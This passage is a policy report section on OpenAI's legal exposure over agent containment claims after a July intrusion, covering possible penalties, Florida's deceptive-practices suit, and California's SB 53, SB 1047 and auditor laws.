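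The state wants an order to stop the alleged practices, money returned to those who lost it, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total only $200,000. The court could instead count violations another way, such as by the number of people misled. An order about future testing could also cost OpenAI far more than $200,000.

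Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June, before the intrusion, under the state's law on deceptive and unfair practices. That case is about harm to ChatGPT users, but it shows how prosecutors can use safety advertising. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* reports that the assurances at issue include a LinkedIn advertisement promising parents "always-on teen safety protections". A complaint could cite an advertisement about isolated agents in the same way.

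### Pending bills and other proposals

No pending bill that would require public containment claims for deployed agents had come to light by early December 2026. Several proposals come close.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI asked California in August to extend SB 53 to require monitoring and stronger cybersecurity while companies train and evaluate models. OpenAI had lobbied against the law a year earlier. One executive told Quiroz-Gutierrez that smaller competitors might struggle with the cost, so the request could also protect OpenAI's lead. The request still addresses the stage at which the July intrusion happened, but customers wouldn't learn from it what the agents they buy can reach.

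In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of SB 1047, a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Scott Wiener, who wrote both that bill and the narrower SB 53, told Pho that SB 53 had been a mistake. At a hearing in October, lawmakers called for a broader set of safeguards (Leathley, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*, 2026).

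WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that California has also enacted a system for recognising independent AI auditors, through AB 1405 and SB 813. This could make it easier to find someone qualified to check a containment claim. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but only of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The final law has no such requirement.

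The federal government, by contrast, is moving toward self-regulation. WilmerHale reports that executives of the top AI companies met President Trump in September and endorsed a plan that favours it. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so Congress could remove California's requirements before the state added containment to them.
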